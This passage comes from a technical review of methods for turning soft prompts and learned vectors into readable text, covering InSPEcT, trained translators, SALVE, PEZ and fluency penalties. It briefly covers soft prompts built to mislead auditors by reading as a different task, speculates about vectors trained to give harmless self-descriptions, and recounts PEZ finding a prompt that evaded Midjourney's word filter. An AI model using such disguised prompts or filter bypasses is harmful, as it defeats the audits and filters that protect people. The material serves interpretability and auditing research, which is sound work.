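Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, tested how much the reader model contributes. On factual questions, such as which currency a country uses, they compared Patchscopes with a model that received the original text. With Llama 3.1 8B, the model given the text answered 64% of questions correctly, and Patchscopes answered 38%. A reader trained to interpret hidden states also reached 64%. So these questions can't show that a method reads anything from the hidden states beyond the input text. In another experiment, the reader knew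 facts that the examined model didn't, and it often answered from its own knowledge.

Only part of this criticism applies to soft prompts. They have no original text to give the reader, so recovering an equivalent text would be a success. But a reader asked about a classification task could still guess "positive or negative" without learning anything from the vectors.

### InSPEcT

InSPEcT adapts Patchscopes to soft prompts. Ramati, Gottesman and Geva (2024), in *Eliciting Textual Descriptions from Representations of Continuous Prompts*, copy the states of all $n$ vectors together, since the meaning may be spread across them:

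1. Run the model on the soft prompt and save its hidden states after layer $\ell$.
2. Write a second prompt that contains a few descriptions of other tasks, followed by $n$ placeholders, each an "x".
3. Run the model on this second prompt up to layer $\ell^*$, and replace the states of the placeholders with the saved ones.
4. Let the model continue writing.

The example descriptions cover tasks such as detecting spam or deciding whether Shakespeare or Marlowe wrote a text. They make the model more likely to continue with a description in the same form. Unlike a nearest-word list, the generated description can be longer or shorter than the soft prompt.

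The team used Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B, in versions trained to follow instructions, and the same five datasets as Khashabi and colleagues. For each dataset they trained 12 soft prompts, three for each length of 7, 14, 28 and 56 vectors, and saved copies during training. They left TREC out of the results because both accuracy and readings were poor. They read each soft prompt three times, with different example descriptions, and scored the texts by class rate,

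$$\text{class rate} = \frac{\text{number of the task's labels that appear in the text}}{\text{number of labels}},$$

and by their word overlap with several correct descriptions.

Some of the texts are much better than any list of nearest words. One soft prompt for AGNews gave "Identify the topic of this article: technology, business, sports, world". The best texts contained every label and had an overlap score of 0.8 to 0.9 out of 1. Label coverage and overlap both rose with the accuracy of the soft prompt, and longer soft prompts were easier to read. In Llama 3, both measures dipped slightly at the highest accuracies, probably because of the soft prompts with seven vectors.

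The link to accuracy is good evidence that the vectors influence the text. The reader model and its examples stay the same throughout training, so guessing alone wouldn't produce the labels more often as the soft prompt improves.

But a text can contain the labels without describing the task. The labels for Subj are "subjective" and "objective", and one of the published "accurate" descriptions is "the objective of this exercise is to assess the subjective value of the answer". It gets a perfect class rate, although "objective" here means a goal. The class rate also doesn't penalize extra labels, so a text that offers "neutral" as a third option for SST-2 scores no lower.

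The soft prompts were trained to make the model write these labels, so the copied states may also make it write them in the second prompt. To test this, one could train soft prompts to sort reviews with arbitrary labels, such as "red" for good and "blue" for bad. A description of the task would mention opinions about films, but if the copied states only make the model write the labels, the text would contain only the colours.

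The SST-5 results show that a reading can leave out some of a soft prompt's behaviour. Many of the texts listed only "good", "bad" and "neutral", and Ramati and colleagues suggest that the soft prompts may not have learned all five grades. Yet with those same soft prompts, the model answered "great" for 55.4% of the reviews graded great and "terrible" for 43.1% of those graded terrible, so it was evidently using both of the labels missing from those texts.

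### A test on biased soft prompts

Ramati and colleagues also looked for clues about how a soft prompt solves its task. They used SNLI, a dataset in which a model decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Some words in SNLI happen to be associated with one answer, so a model can learn to rely on them. The team trained ten soft prompts of 14 vectors each and changed the second prompt to ask which features the task uses.

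As training progressed, words with these accidental associations appeared more often than with the untrained soft prompts, while common words and randomly chosen words became slightly less frequent. Comparing with untrained prompts is the right way to control for guessing, because the reader and the question are the same in both cases.

They then compared the model's answers with the correct ones. If the associated answer is correct for 65% of the examples containing a word and the model gives it for 70%, the bias is five percentage points. The bias was generally positive when the reading contained a biased word and around zero on average when it didn't, a highly significant difference ($p \approx 3 \times 10^{-11}$).

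That is the closest any of these methods comes to the audit people want. The p-value overstates the evidence, though, because many of the readings come from successive copies of the same ten soft prompts. Training could also increase both biased words and biased answers even if the two are not otherwise connected. Comparing soft prompts at the same stage of training would help rule this out.

### The choice of layers

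The user of InSPEcT has to choose which layer to copy from and which to copy into. A model with 32 layers has $32 \times 32 = 1{,}024$ combinations. Kongsomjit and colleagues report that most produce nonsense, and that neither the InSPEcT paper nor its code recommends a pair. Trying every combination took about 25 minutes per task.

The search creates a problem beyond the cost if it uses the correct labels to pick the winner. Suppose that a useless pair of layers produces both "positive" and "negative" by accident 0.5% of the time. If the pairs were independent, the probability that at least one of 1,024 did so would be

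$$1 - 0.995^{1024} \approx 99\%.$$

An auditor also has no correct labels for choosing the layers, so the fair procedure is to choose them on some tasks and use them unchanged on others.

Kongsomjit and colleagues did this with a large collection of classification tasks, and InSPEcT recovered none of the labels. For a soft prompt about musical instruments, it repeated one of its own examples, the question about Shakespeare and Marlowe. InSPEcT did much better on the five usual datasets, where the researchers used each dataset to search for layers.

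The contrast may exaggerate the effect of the search. The new collection has less predictable labels than "positive" and "negative", and the team used only 50 of its tasks to choose the layers. InSPEcT also seems sensitive to how the soft prompts were trained, since it gave worse results when the team switched to its own training code.

### A trained translator

Instead of relying on a model's existing ability to read its soft prompts, Kongsomjit and colleagues trained a model to do it. They started from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the model for which they had trained the soft prompts, and adjusted a small number of added weights $\phi$. Given a soft prompt $P$ and a correct description with tokens $t_1, t_2, \dots$, the training minimises

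$$-\sum_k \log p_\phi(t_k \mid P, t_1, \dots, t_{k-1}).$$

This requires many soft prompts with known descriptions. The team built two collections, with 20 vectors in each soft prompt. The first covers 5,500 artificial classification tasks. For each task, a language model invented five related labels, such as "music, films, books, art, software", and wrote 100 sentences per label. The translator had to produce the list of labels. The second collection covers 539 training tasks and 96 test tasks of many kinds, from summarising to translating. For these, the translator had to produce the written instructions. The team used ten paraphrases of each set of instructions to make up for the small number of tasks.

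On label sets kept out of training, the first translator recovered 80% of the labels. Its F1 score, which also penalises wrong additions, was 0.68, which implies that about four in ten of the words it listed were wrong. For the instruments "drum, piano, violin, flute, guitar", its output included all five plus a harp, a cello and a banjo.

Recovering one label makes the others easier to guess, because each set covers a narrow topic. A model given only "piano" might well list a violin, a guitar, a flute and a drum. Giving an ordinary language model one correct label and asking for four more would show how much of the 80% comes from such guesses. They can't explain every result, because the translator recovered "braille" from a soft prompt for "gps, lidar, braille, sonar, radar", and hardly anyone would guess "braille" from the other four.

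The translator also did better than InSPEcT on the five datasets from the earlier study. Each cell gives the share of labels found, followed by the F1 score.

| Dataset | Translator | InSPEcT |
|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 1.00 / 1.00 | 1.00 / 1.00 |
| SST-5 | 1.00 / 0.71 | 0.60 / 0.40 |
| Subj | 1.00 / 0.80 | 1.00 / 0.50 |
| AGNews | 1.00 / 0.57 | 1.00 / 0.44 |
| TREC | 0.83 / 0.62 | 0.16 / 0.18 |

Good readings didn't require accurate soft prompts. One soft prompt picked the right label out of five only 41% of the time, yet its reading included all five labels. Kongsomjit and colleagues suggest that the soft prompt may contain the right instructions but the model can't carry them out. A simpler explanation is that learning which labels are allowed is easier than learning to choose between "pity", "mercy" and "compassion".

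### Using the translations as prompts

Kongsomjit and colleagues tested the second translator on the 96 test tasks by giving Llama the translator's descriptions instead of the soft prompts. They measured how much Llama's answers overlapped with the correct ones, on a scale from 0 to 1. The soft prompts scored about 0.70 and the descriptions 0.22, which is about 32% of the soft prompts' score. InSPEcT's texts reached 13%.

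The 32% is a share of the raw score, not of the improvement over a generic prompt with no information about the task. Such a prompt also scores above zero, though apparently no higher than InSPEcT's roughly 0.09. Subtracting the generic prompt's score would reduce the translator's share to between 21% and 32%.

Correct text doesn't do much better in this test, though. The original human instructions scored only about 0.24 on the training tasks, so the translations come fairly close to what a true description achieves. Most of the remaining gap is between text and soft prompts in general. The soft prompts had learned the exact form of the answers as well as the task, which matters a lot when the score depends on matching words.

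Some of the 0.22 comes from selection. The team generated ten descriptions for each soft prompt, tried them on the task's training examples and kept the best. Without this step, the score was 0.18. Choosing on training examples and reporting on separate test examples is fair for finding a good prompt, but it is less convincing as a reading of the vectors, because the training examples also help to pick the text. A useful control would be to generate ten descriptions from another task's soft prompt and select among them in the same way.

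In the published examples, the translations tend to have the right labels but made-up details about the task. One task asks whether the second of two sentences could have caused the first, with the answers "plausible" and "not plausible". The translation had both labels right but described the task as judging explanations for plot holes. For Subj, the translation had the right labels but added that the texts were Amazon food reviews. The labels probably came from the vectors, and the rest from the instructions the translator was trained on.

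The second translator failed completely on SST-5, describing the task as sorting sentences into "INVITATION", "RETWEET" and "INFO". The first translator had recovered all five sentiment grades from a soft prompt for the same dataset, so the information was available. The wrong description is fluent and specific, and a reader without the original dataset would have no reason to doubt it.

Kongsomjit and colleagues acknowledge a more basic limitation: the translator learns to describe a task but not how the soft prompt solves it. All its target descriptions come from the task. If two soft prompts for ranking job applicants differed only in that one was biased, the correct training target for both would be the same harmless sentence, so better accuracy on this objective wouldn't help an auditor tell them apart. The team proposes training on tasks made of known smaller steps. For an audit, the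 training data would also need pairs of soft prompts that do the same task in different ways, with descriptions that mention the difference.

### Models describing learned words

A learned word raises the same question on a smaller scale, since it is a single trained vector that people can use in a sentence. Hewitt and colleagues had argued for using such words to name unfamiliar concepts. In *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, they and Oyvind Tafjord asked Gemma-3-4B what its new words meant.

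Researchers trained each learned word on answers with some property, such as being short or flattering, but never on a description of that property. Then they asked Gemma for synonyms of the word and asked it 12 open questions about the word. A stronger model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, condensed the replies into one instruction. To test the instruction and the synonyms, the researchers substituted each for the learned word and measured how much of the gap between Gemma's normal answers and the training answers it closed.

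| Property | Learned word | Condensed description | Best synonym |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long answers | 36% | 39% | 24% |
| Short answers | 105% | 110% | 58% |
| One sentence | 98% | 98% | 86% |
| Frequent use of "like" | 103% | 32% | 5% |
| Flattery | 103% | 100% | 33% |
| Refusal | 95% | 76% | 44% |
| Wrong answers | 103% | 127% | 24% |
| Average | 92% | 83% | 39% |

The descriptions work nearly as well as the words themselves, far better than the translator's result. But the concepts are simpler, and most are easy to request in plain English.

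A high score still doesn't guarantee an accurate description. The description of the word for wrong answers led to answers that scored even higher for wrongness than the training answers. But it was an instruction to be confused or unhelpful, and often to reply with one random word or a string of characters. Following it prevents correct answers, but that behaviour is much stranger than answering incorrectly.

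Some of the synonyms seem to come from the starting words. The word for short answers started from "accurate", and its synonyms included "exact", "precise" and "accurate" itself. The word for frequent use of "like" started from "single", and its synonyms were "solitary", "lone", "isolated" and "single". So starting words can persist in the synonyms as well as in nearest-word lists. They can also affect the test, since asking for an "accurate" answer already closed 27% of the gap for short answers.

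As their one control, the researchers asked Gemma nearly the same questions without the new word and gave both sets of replies to Gemini. This helps remove Gemma's usual way of talking about itself. Asking about the starting word before training would also show which parts of the description were already there.

Even so, describing a behaviour is hard to separate from displaying it. The questions included a request for an answer of the new kind, so the word could change how Gemma wrote its replies. The researchers suspect that Gemini sometimes relied on the frequent "like" in the replies rather than on any explanation of it. One could test this by having Gemini describe the new word from ordinary answers alone, then checking whether adding Gemma's explanations improves the description.

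Synonyms can also be faithful without making sense to people. Gemma suggested "lack" as one synonym for a word that meant one-sentence answers. Asking for "a lack answer" reduced the average length from 42.9 sentences to 15.8, and the same request reduced Gemini's median from 37 sentences to 4. The researchers call such words machine-only synonyms.

### Asking the model to repeat its prompt

Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026), in *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, use a more direct method, SALVE, to get the text. They train a soft prompt of 128 vectors in place of the system prompt, ask the model to repeat its system prompt, and then check the resulting text against data.

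The model often gives a generic reply, such as saying that it is a helpful assistant. *Meta Inverse Prompting for Video Generative Models* (2026) reports a similar failure with another method, in which a soft prompt early in training produced a remark about "unrelated video clips and descriptions". SALVE deals with this problem by building the text one sentence at a time. In each of up to 12 rounds, it generates 16 continuations for each of four drafts, uses each draft as a system prompt, and keeps the four that best predict the training data.

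The experiment has a known right answer. A model with the instruction to love a certain animal wrote continuations of number sequences, and Hu and colleagues trained the soft prompt on 10,000 of these. For a model with system prompt $s$, the expected loss on such data is a constant plus the average divergence between its predictions and those under the original prompt $s^*$:

$$\mathcal{L}(s) = \text{constant} + \mathbb{E}_x\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p(\cdot \mid x, s^*) \,\|\, p(\cdot \mid x, s)\big).$$

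The divergence is zero when $s = s^*$, so no other text can do better on average, and under mild conditions none does as well.

SALVE's text named the right animal in 18 of 20 runs. Seven methods that searched for text without learning a soft prompt never named it. On new data, the recovered texts closed about 76% of the gap in loss between an empty prompt and the original. They also made the model name the animal as its favourite 88% of the time, compared with 98% with the original prompt and 4% with no prompt.

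Since the data consisted of numbers, the model is unlikely to have guessed the animal's name by chance. It probably did add other parts of the text itself. The original instruction for cats was only to love them and think about them, but SALVE's version also described an "enthusiastic and knowledgeable assistant". To separate the effect of the vectors from that of the selection, one could start from the soft prompt for dogs and select drafts using the data for cats. If the final text named cats, the name would have come mainly from the selection.

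In *Your Model Already Knows Don't Teach It, Learn to Ask It*, a comparable check without the soft prompt reproduced most of the benefit of the generated descriptions. The animal experiment is much more encouraging, but its soft prompts had short text equivalents, which a soft prompt trained on an ordinary task may lack.

An auditor who receives only the vectors could still use the method by running the model with the soft prompt and scoring drafts on how well they predict its answers. For the job applicant prompt, those answers would have to cover applicants from the group it ranks lower. Otherwise a draft that omitted the bias would predict the answers just as well as one that included it.

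## Training prompts to stay close to words

Some methods change the training so that it produces words, or vectors that stay near words, rather than interpreting a soft prompt after training. Most search for a text prompt and use gradients only as a guide, so the model receives exactly the words a person reads. Others train a soft prompt and try to keep it close to language, but the words read from it may still misdescribe it.

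### Projecting at every step

Wen, Jain and colleagues (2023), in *Hard Prompts Made Easy*, introduced a method called PEZ. It keeps a sequence of vectors $P$ in the background but gives the model only their nearest tokens:

1. Set $P$ to the embeddings of some tokens from the vocabulary.
2. Find the nearest token to each vector, and call the embeddings of these tokens $P'$. Leave $P$ as it is.
3. Run the frozen model with $P'$, and compute the loss and its gradient there.
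4. Subtract a small multiple of that gradient from $P$, not from $P'$.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4, and at the end return the nearest tokens of $P$.

With $\eta$ for the step size and $\ell$ for the loss, each update is

$$P'_t = \text{proj}(P_t), \qquad P_{t+1} = P_t - \eta \, \nabla \ell(P'_t).$$

Training an ordinary soft prompt and projecting it to words once at the end optimises only the vectors. The loss may be low at the vectors but high at their nearest words, and by then it is too late for training to correct this. PEZ instead computes every loss on a real piece of text.

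An older approach also projects at every step but overwrites the vectors with the tokens' embeddings, so it easily gets stuck. In the toy vocabulary used earlier, B at $(2, 0)$ and C at $(3, -1)$ are 1.41 apart, so a vector that starts at B has to move 0.71 towards C before C becomes the nearest word. Suppose that the gradient at B produces a move of 0.2 in that direction. B is still the nearest word after this move, so the older method resets the vector to B and repeats the same step forever. PEZ applies each move to $P$ without resetting it, so the moves add up. After four of them, $P$ is 0.8 from B, its nearest word is C, and the model receives C from then on.

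Larger steps would also get the older method unstuck, but Wen and colleagues found that the right step size varied a lot between models. PEZ can also go wrong, because the gradient at B describes the loss only very close to B, and C is far enough away that it may be worse. The team therefore checked the prompts on held-out examples every 100 steps and stopped training early.

### The prompts that PEZ finds

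With ten tokens and GPT-2 Large, the accuracies were:

| Dataset | No learned prompt | PEZ | PEZ with fluency penalty | Soft prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 (film reviews) | 80.8 | 88.1 | 88.1 | 93.4 |
| AGNews (news topics) | 58.3 | 77.1 | 76.9 | 92.8 |
| Amazon (product reviews) | not given | 87.7 | 87.8 | 94.7 |

The text kept 58% of the soft prompt's gain on SST-2 and 54% on AGNews. The nearest words of the finished detection prompts kept only 24%, and even that figure was doubtful, but the models and tasks differ too much for a direct comparison. With only two AGNews training examples per class, the text kept about 76% of the gain. A soft prompt is less constrained than text, but it probably needs more data to benefit from that.

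The prompts indicate the subject better than most nearest-word lists do, but they are not sentences. One for SST-2 reads "negative vibeThis immatureollywood MandarinollywoodThis energetic screenplay." Wen and colleagues say none of the methods they compared produced coherent English. They started these prompts from the answer labels, but every token moved away from its starting word during training, so the search seems to have found "negative" again rather than kept it.

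The projection can also use a restricted vocabulary. In an experiment on prompts for generating images, the team allowed only tokens from a bank of keywords, and the generated pictures resembled the originals slightly more on all four datasets. Restricting the vocabulary changes the prompt itself, unlike filtering a finished list.

Text prompts can also move between models. Five prompts found on GPT-2 Large raised accuracy on SST-2 from 58.7% to 72.4% in OPT, a model about nine times as large. The soft prompt can't be used in most of the other models because its vectors have the wrong width.

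### Penalising unnatural text

A fluency penalty rewards prompts that a language model finds predictable. Shi, Han and colleagues (2022), in *Toward Human Readable Prompt Tuning*, minimise

$$\mathcal{E}(P) = -\lambda_{\text{task}} \log p_\theta(y \mid [P; x]) \;-\; \lambda_{\text{fluency}} \log p_\theta(P), \qquad \lambda_{\text{task}} + \lambda_{\text{fluency}} = 1.$$

The first term is the usual task loss. The second scores the prompt one position at a time:

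$$\log p_\theta(P) = \sum_{l=2}^{L} \log \frac{\exp(h_{l-1} \cdot p_l)}{\sum_{w} \exp(h_{l-1} \cdot e_w)},$$

where $h_{l-1}$ is the model's final hidden state at the previous position. Their method, FluentPrompt, projects and overwrites at every step, and adds random noise that shrinks over time so that different runs find different prompts.

Some of the prompts found for GPT-2 Large are much easier to read than anything in the word lists. The prompt `Kubrick, "The Shining` gave 87.5% accuracy on SST-2, with a perplexity of 13. A prompt found without the noise or the penalty reached 87.6%, but it was a jumble with a perplexity above a million. For product reviews, "mascara" followed by two line breaks reached 82.2%, compared with 75.8% for no prompt.

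These are selected five-token examples, and the averages for ten-token prompts are less encouraging. On SST-2, the penalty lowered the average log perplexity from 13.75 to 9.86, which corresponds to a fall in perplexity from about 940,000 to 19,000. That is still far from natural text, since assigning equal probability to all of GPT-2's 50,257 tokens would give a perplexity of 50,257. Even a prompt with very low perplexity may not be readable. The most predictable example for AGNews, with a perplexity of 2.4, was part of a wiki's web address ending in "Superhero". GPT-2's training data presumably included many addresses like it.

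Shi and colleagues also asked why the prompts work, and part of their answer has little to do with what the words say. Several prompts for judging reviews contain negative words, such as "disappointing". GPT-2 favours some answer labels before it has read any review, and a negative word can offset a preference for "positive". To measure this, the team gave the model a neutral text such as "This is a movie review" and computed the entropy of its answer,

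$$H = -\sum_{y} p(y) \log p(y),$$

which is highest when the model considers all labels equally likely. Across the prompts, entropy correlated with accuracy at 0.61 on SST-2, 0.75 on Amazon and 0.43 on AGNews. A reader who saw "disappointing" might think that the prompt tells the model to expect bad films, when its main effect may be to remove a bias.

They also found that effective prompts relate to the task's subject. The evidence for this is weaker, because they compared the ten best prompts with random sentences and not with tuned prompts that worked badly. They then searched for prompts with balanced answers and a relevant subject, without using any correct labels, and accuracy on SST-2 rose from 66.5% to 88.2%. This is good evidence that the two properties matter together, though it doesn't separate their effects.

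None of the prompts stated the task or gave an instruction. Shi and colleagues suggest this may be because GPT-2 was never trained to follow instructions.

### What readability costs

Patel and colleagues set out to measure the trade-off directly. Of their two criteria, a prompt made of real tokens already meets faithfulness. That leaves scrutability, so they add perplexity to the task loss:

$$J(w) = \ell(w) + \lambda \cdot \text{perplexity}(w).$$

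They planned to use this objective with PEZ, on T5-small and the yes/no questions of BoolQ, but PEZ without the penalty reached only 38% accuracy, the same as no prompt, so they never tried it with the penalty. The best soft prompts reached 62%. The right answer to about 62% of BoolQ's questions is "yes", so the soft prompts may only make the model answer "yes" every time. "Yes" also appears repeatedly among their nearest words, alongside Romanian words such as "pretul" ("the price"). The experiment therefore doesn't show how much accuracy is lost by making prompts readable.

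The trade-off comes from RLPrompt, a method in which a small trained network writes prompts and reinforcement learning rewards it for the accuracy they achieve. The team added perplexity to the reward. The prompts were for DistilGPT2, a very small model, and the larger GPT2-XL computed the perplexity. On SST-2, where guessing gives 50%, the results were:

| Tokens | Reward | Accuracy | Sample prompt |
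|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | accuracy only | 81% | Role Owner Media Widget profoundly |
| 5 | accuracy and perplexity (weight 0.01) | 71% | Buffer Response Pattern Cache absolutely |
| 5 | perplexity only | 50% | Site Style Set Style : |
| 15 | accuracy only | 78% | Platform Offline Remote Student Station… |
| 15 | accuracy and perplexity (weight 0.01) | 69% | Site Site Site Manager Manager… |

The penalty reduced the gain over guessing by about a third and did not make the prompts more readable. Patel and colleagues describe the words as mostly about computers, unrelated to film reviews, and different each time. They got somewhat better results when rewriting Yelp reviews in another style, where the penalty lowered the content score by about 10% and real words such as "description" replaced tokens such as "Ggrated".

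They conclude that there is a "fundamental trade-off" between interpretability and performance. But they measured a trade-off between perplexity and performance, in one very small model and without error bars. The SST-2 prompts never became interpretable, so we can't tell from them how much performance an interpretable prompt would lose. They themselves suggest that perplexity may be a poor proxy for interpretability.

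Shi and colleagues found the opposite effect, because their penalty raised accuracy by 1.3 points on SST-2, 1.9 on AGNews and 11.1 on Amazon. This can't happen to the training loss if the search is perfect. Let $w_1$ and $w_2$ be the best prompts for penalty weights $\lambda_1 < \lambda_2$, and let $F$ be the penalty. Since each prompt is the best for its own weight,

$$\ell(w_1) + \lambda_1 F(w_1) \le \ell(w_2) + \lambda_1 F(w_2), \qquad \ell(w_2) + \lambda_2 F(w_2) \le \ell(w_1) + \lambda_2 F(w_1).$$

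Adding the two inequalities gives $F(w_2) \le F(w_1)$, and the first then gives $\ell(w_1) \le \ell(w_2)$, so a larger penalty never lowers the best achievable loss. If accuracy rises, the penalty must have helped the search or helped the prompt work on new examples.

The large gain on Amazon seems more likely to come from the penalty helping the search. Adding the same penalty to PEZ, which searches differently, changed accuracy by about 0.1 points on all three datasets. *ADAPT* (2026), which searches for text that strongly activates a chosen feature inside a language model, tested whether a fluency penalty would keep the search from getting trapped in gibberish. Larger penalties made the search worse.

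*ADAPT* also measured readability by asking people instead of computing perplexity. Three raters, one of them an author, scored prompts for 60 features by how clearly each prompt showed the pattern its feature responds to. When the search had no fluency penalty, prompts that activated the feature more strongly were also more interpretable (a correlation of 0.645). This may be because the text that activates a feature most strongly is often an example of its pattern. There is less reason to expect the same in classification, because many different texts can make a model more likely to answer "positive" or "negative".

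### Why gibberish can win

Nando Tezoh, Umar and colleagues (2026), in *BayesPrompt*, explain gibberish as the result of a badly posed question. A search that only asks which prompt makes an answer most likely ignores how likely anyone is to write that prompt. For a question $q$ and an answer $a$, they propose to minimise

$$-\log p(a \mid q) - \log p(q).$$

By Bayes' rule, this finds the most probable question given the answer. The second term is a fluency penalty, but Bayes' rule now justifies its weight, which is equal to the first term's.

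The argument is convincing for a single answer but weakens as the dataset grows. With $n$ examples, the same rule gives

$$-\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p(y_i \mid q, x_i) \;-\; \log p(q),$$

so each new example adds to the first term while the second stays the same. Take a ten-token prompt at the average that Shi and colleagues report without a penalty. Its nine scored tokens contribute about $9 \times 13.75 \approx 124$ to the second term, and ordinary text with a perplexity of 50 contributes about 35. The gibberish has to make up a difference of 89. With one example that is practically impossible. With 10,000 examples, it only has to make each correct answer about 0.9% more probable. The weight of 0.003 that Shi and colleagues chose corresponds to a dataset of roughly 330 examples, so on a larger dataset it favours fluency more than Bayes' rule would.

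The right objective isn't enough either. Nando Tezoh and colleagues worked with 371 trivia questions and a Llama model of one billion parameters. A token-swapping search with the fluency term and PEZ both made the answers about as probable as the true questions did, but their prompts remained noticeably less fluent. The team's own method samples questions instead. It repeatedly proposes to replace, insert or delete a token in the current question $q$, and accepts the new question $q'$ with probability

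$$\min\left(1,\; \frac{p(a, q')\, Q(q \mid q')}{p(a, q)\, Q(q' \mid q)}\right),$$

where $Q$ is the probability of proposing that change. This came closest to the true questions in fluency, with slightly less probable answers. It also had a head start. The sampler began from a question written by a model trained to work backwards from answers, while the other searches in this comparison began from random tokens.

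### Fluent text that doesn't describe the task

Khashabi and colleagues object to the whole idea of maximising usefulness and readability together. They consider the problem

$$\max_{P} \;\; p(D \mid P) \times p(\text{proj}(P)),$$

where the first factor measures how well the vectors do the task and the second how natural their nearest words are. Since a soft prompt can do one task and read as another, some solutions will score highly on both factors while the text is irrelevant or even contradicts the task.

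PEZ and FluentPrompt avoid this version of the problem by testing the nearest words in both factors, so the prompt's performance has to come from the text and not from a separate vector. Khashabi and colleagues argue that a search over word probabilities has the same problem, because a weighted mixture of embeddings is itself a soft prompt. This is true only when the model receives mixtures rather than single tokens.

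A milder form of the objection still applies, because neither factor requires the text to describe the task. The search may therefore settle on fluent words that work for some other reason. The Kubrick prompt, for example, names a film and doesn't mention judging anything. Nando Tezoh and colleagues report a similar result from *Prompts have evil twins*, where a fluency term produced fluent prompts that barely resembled the originals they imitated.

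Shi and colleagues added a term that rewards relevance. In the version that needs no labels, they also maximise $\log p(x \mid P)$, the probability of the task's inputs after the prompt. A prompt about films makes film reviews more predictable, so this term favours prompts on the right subject. But it can't distinguish a prompt for judging reviews from one for summarising them, because both tasks have the same inputs. Khashabi and colleagues mention task-specific constraints as another option, but these require knowing beforehand what a sensible prompt would look like.

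An auditor can read every word of a text prompt and may still not predict its effect. Wen and colleagues used PEZ to find a prompt that got around a filter in the image generator Midjourney. Midjourney had banned the word "Afghan" because of a copyrighted photograph of an Afghan girl, but the prompt reproduced the picture without using that word.

### Vectors that only stay near words

Training a soft prompt to stay close to words doesn't ensure that its nearest words represent it faithfully if the model still receives vectors. Khashabi and colleagues used this kind of training to make their misleading prompts. Closeness isn't enough even when nobody intends to mislead. The mathematics prompt that Zhang and colleagues examined kept a cosine similarity of 0.999 to its starting words but still did far more than those words did. Patel and colleagues mention an earlier method that pulls soft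 prompts towards handwritten ones, and object that it requires a good handwritten prompt to begin with.

*Interpretable soft prompt tuning via self-verbalization* (2026) tries to keep the soft prompt's effects, rather than its position, close to language. During training, the learned vector is placed inside a short sentence, such as "Please" followed by the vector and a full stop. This is meant to make the model process the vector as it would a word in that place. To check this, the researchers used sparse autoencoders, which split a model's internal activity into features that people can often name. An ordinary soft prompt that made the model answer in Spanish activated few or no Spanish-related features, but one trained inside the sentence did activate them. When the researchers asked the model what it had been told, it correctly replied "Please respond in Spanish."

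The method also worked for concise answers and wrong answers, according to the project's summary, which gives no success rates. The results were less clear for a soft prompt that imitated a dramatic, literary style produced by directly changing the model's internal activity. The model's descriptions of this prompt varied between writing like William S. Burroughs, writing like J. G. Ballard, and writing in the voice of characters who don't seem to exist, and none covered the whole behaviour.

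Putting the vector in a sentence makes a description easier to obtain, but the description can still be wrong. Someone could probably train a misleading vector inside the same sentence, for example by also rewarding a harmless answer when the model is asked what the vector means. The replacement test would be easy to run for the simple behaviours, because their descriptions are already instructions. For the literary style, one could insert each description in turn and see which parts of the behaviour it reproduces.
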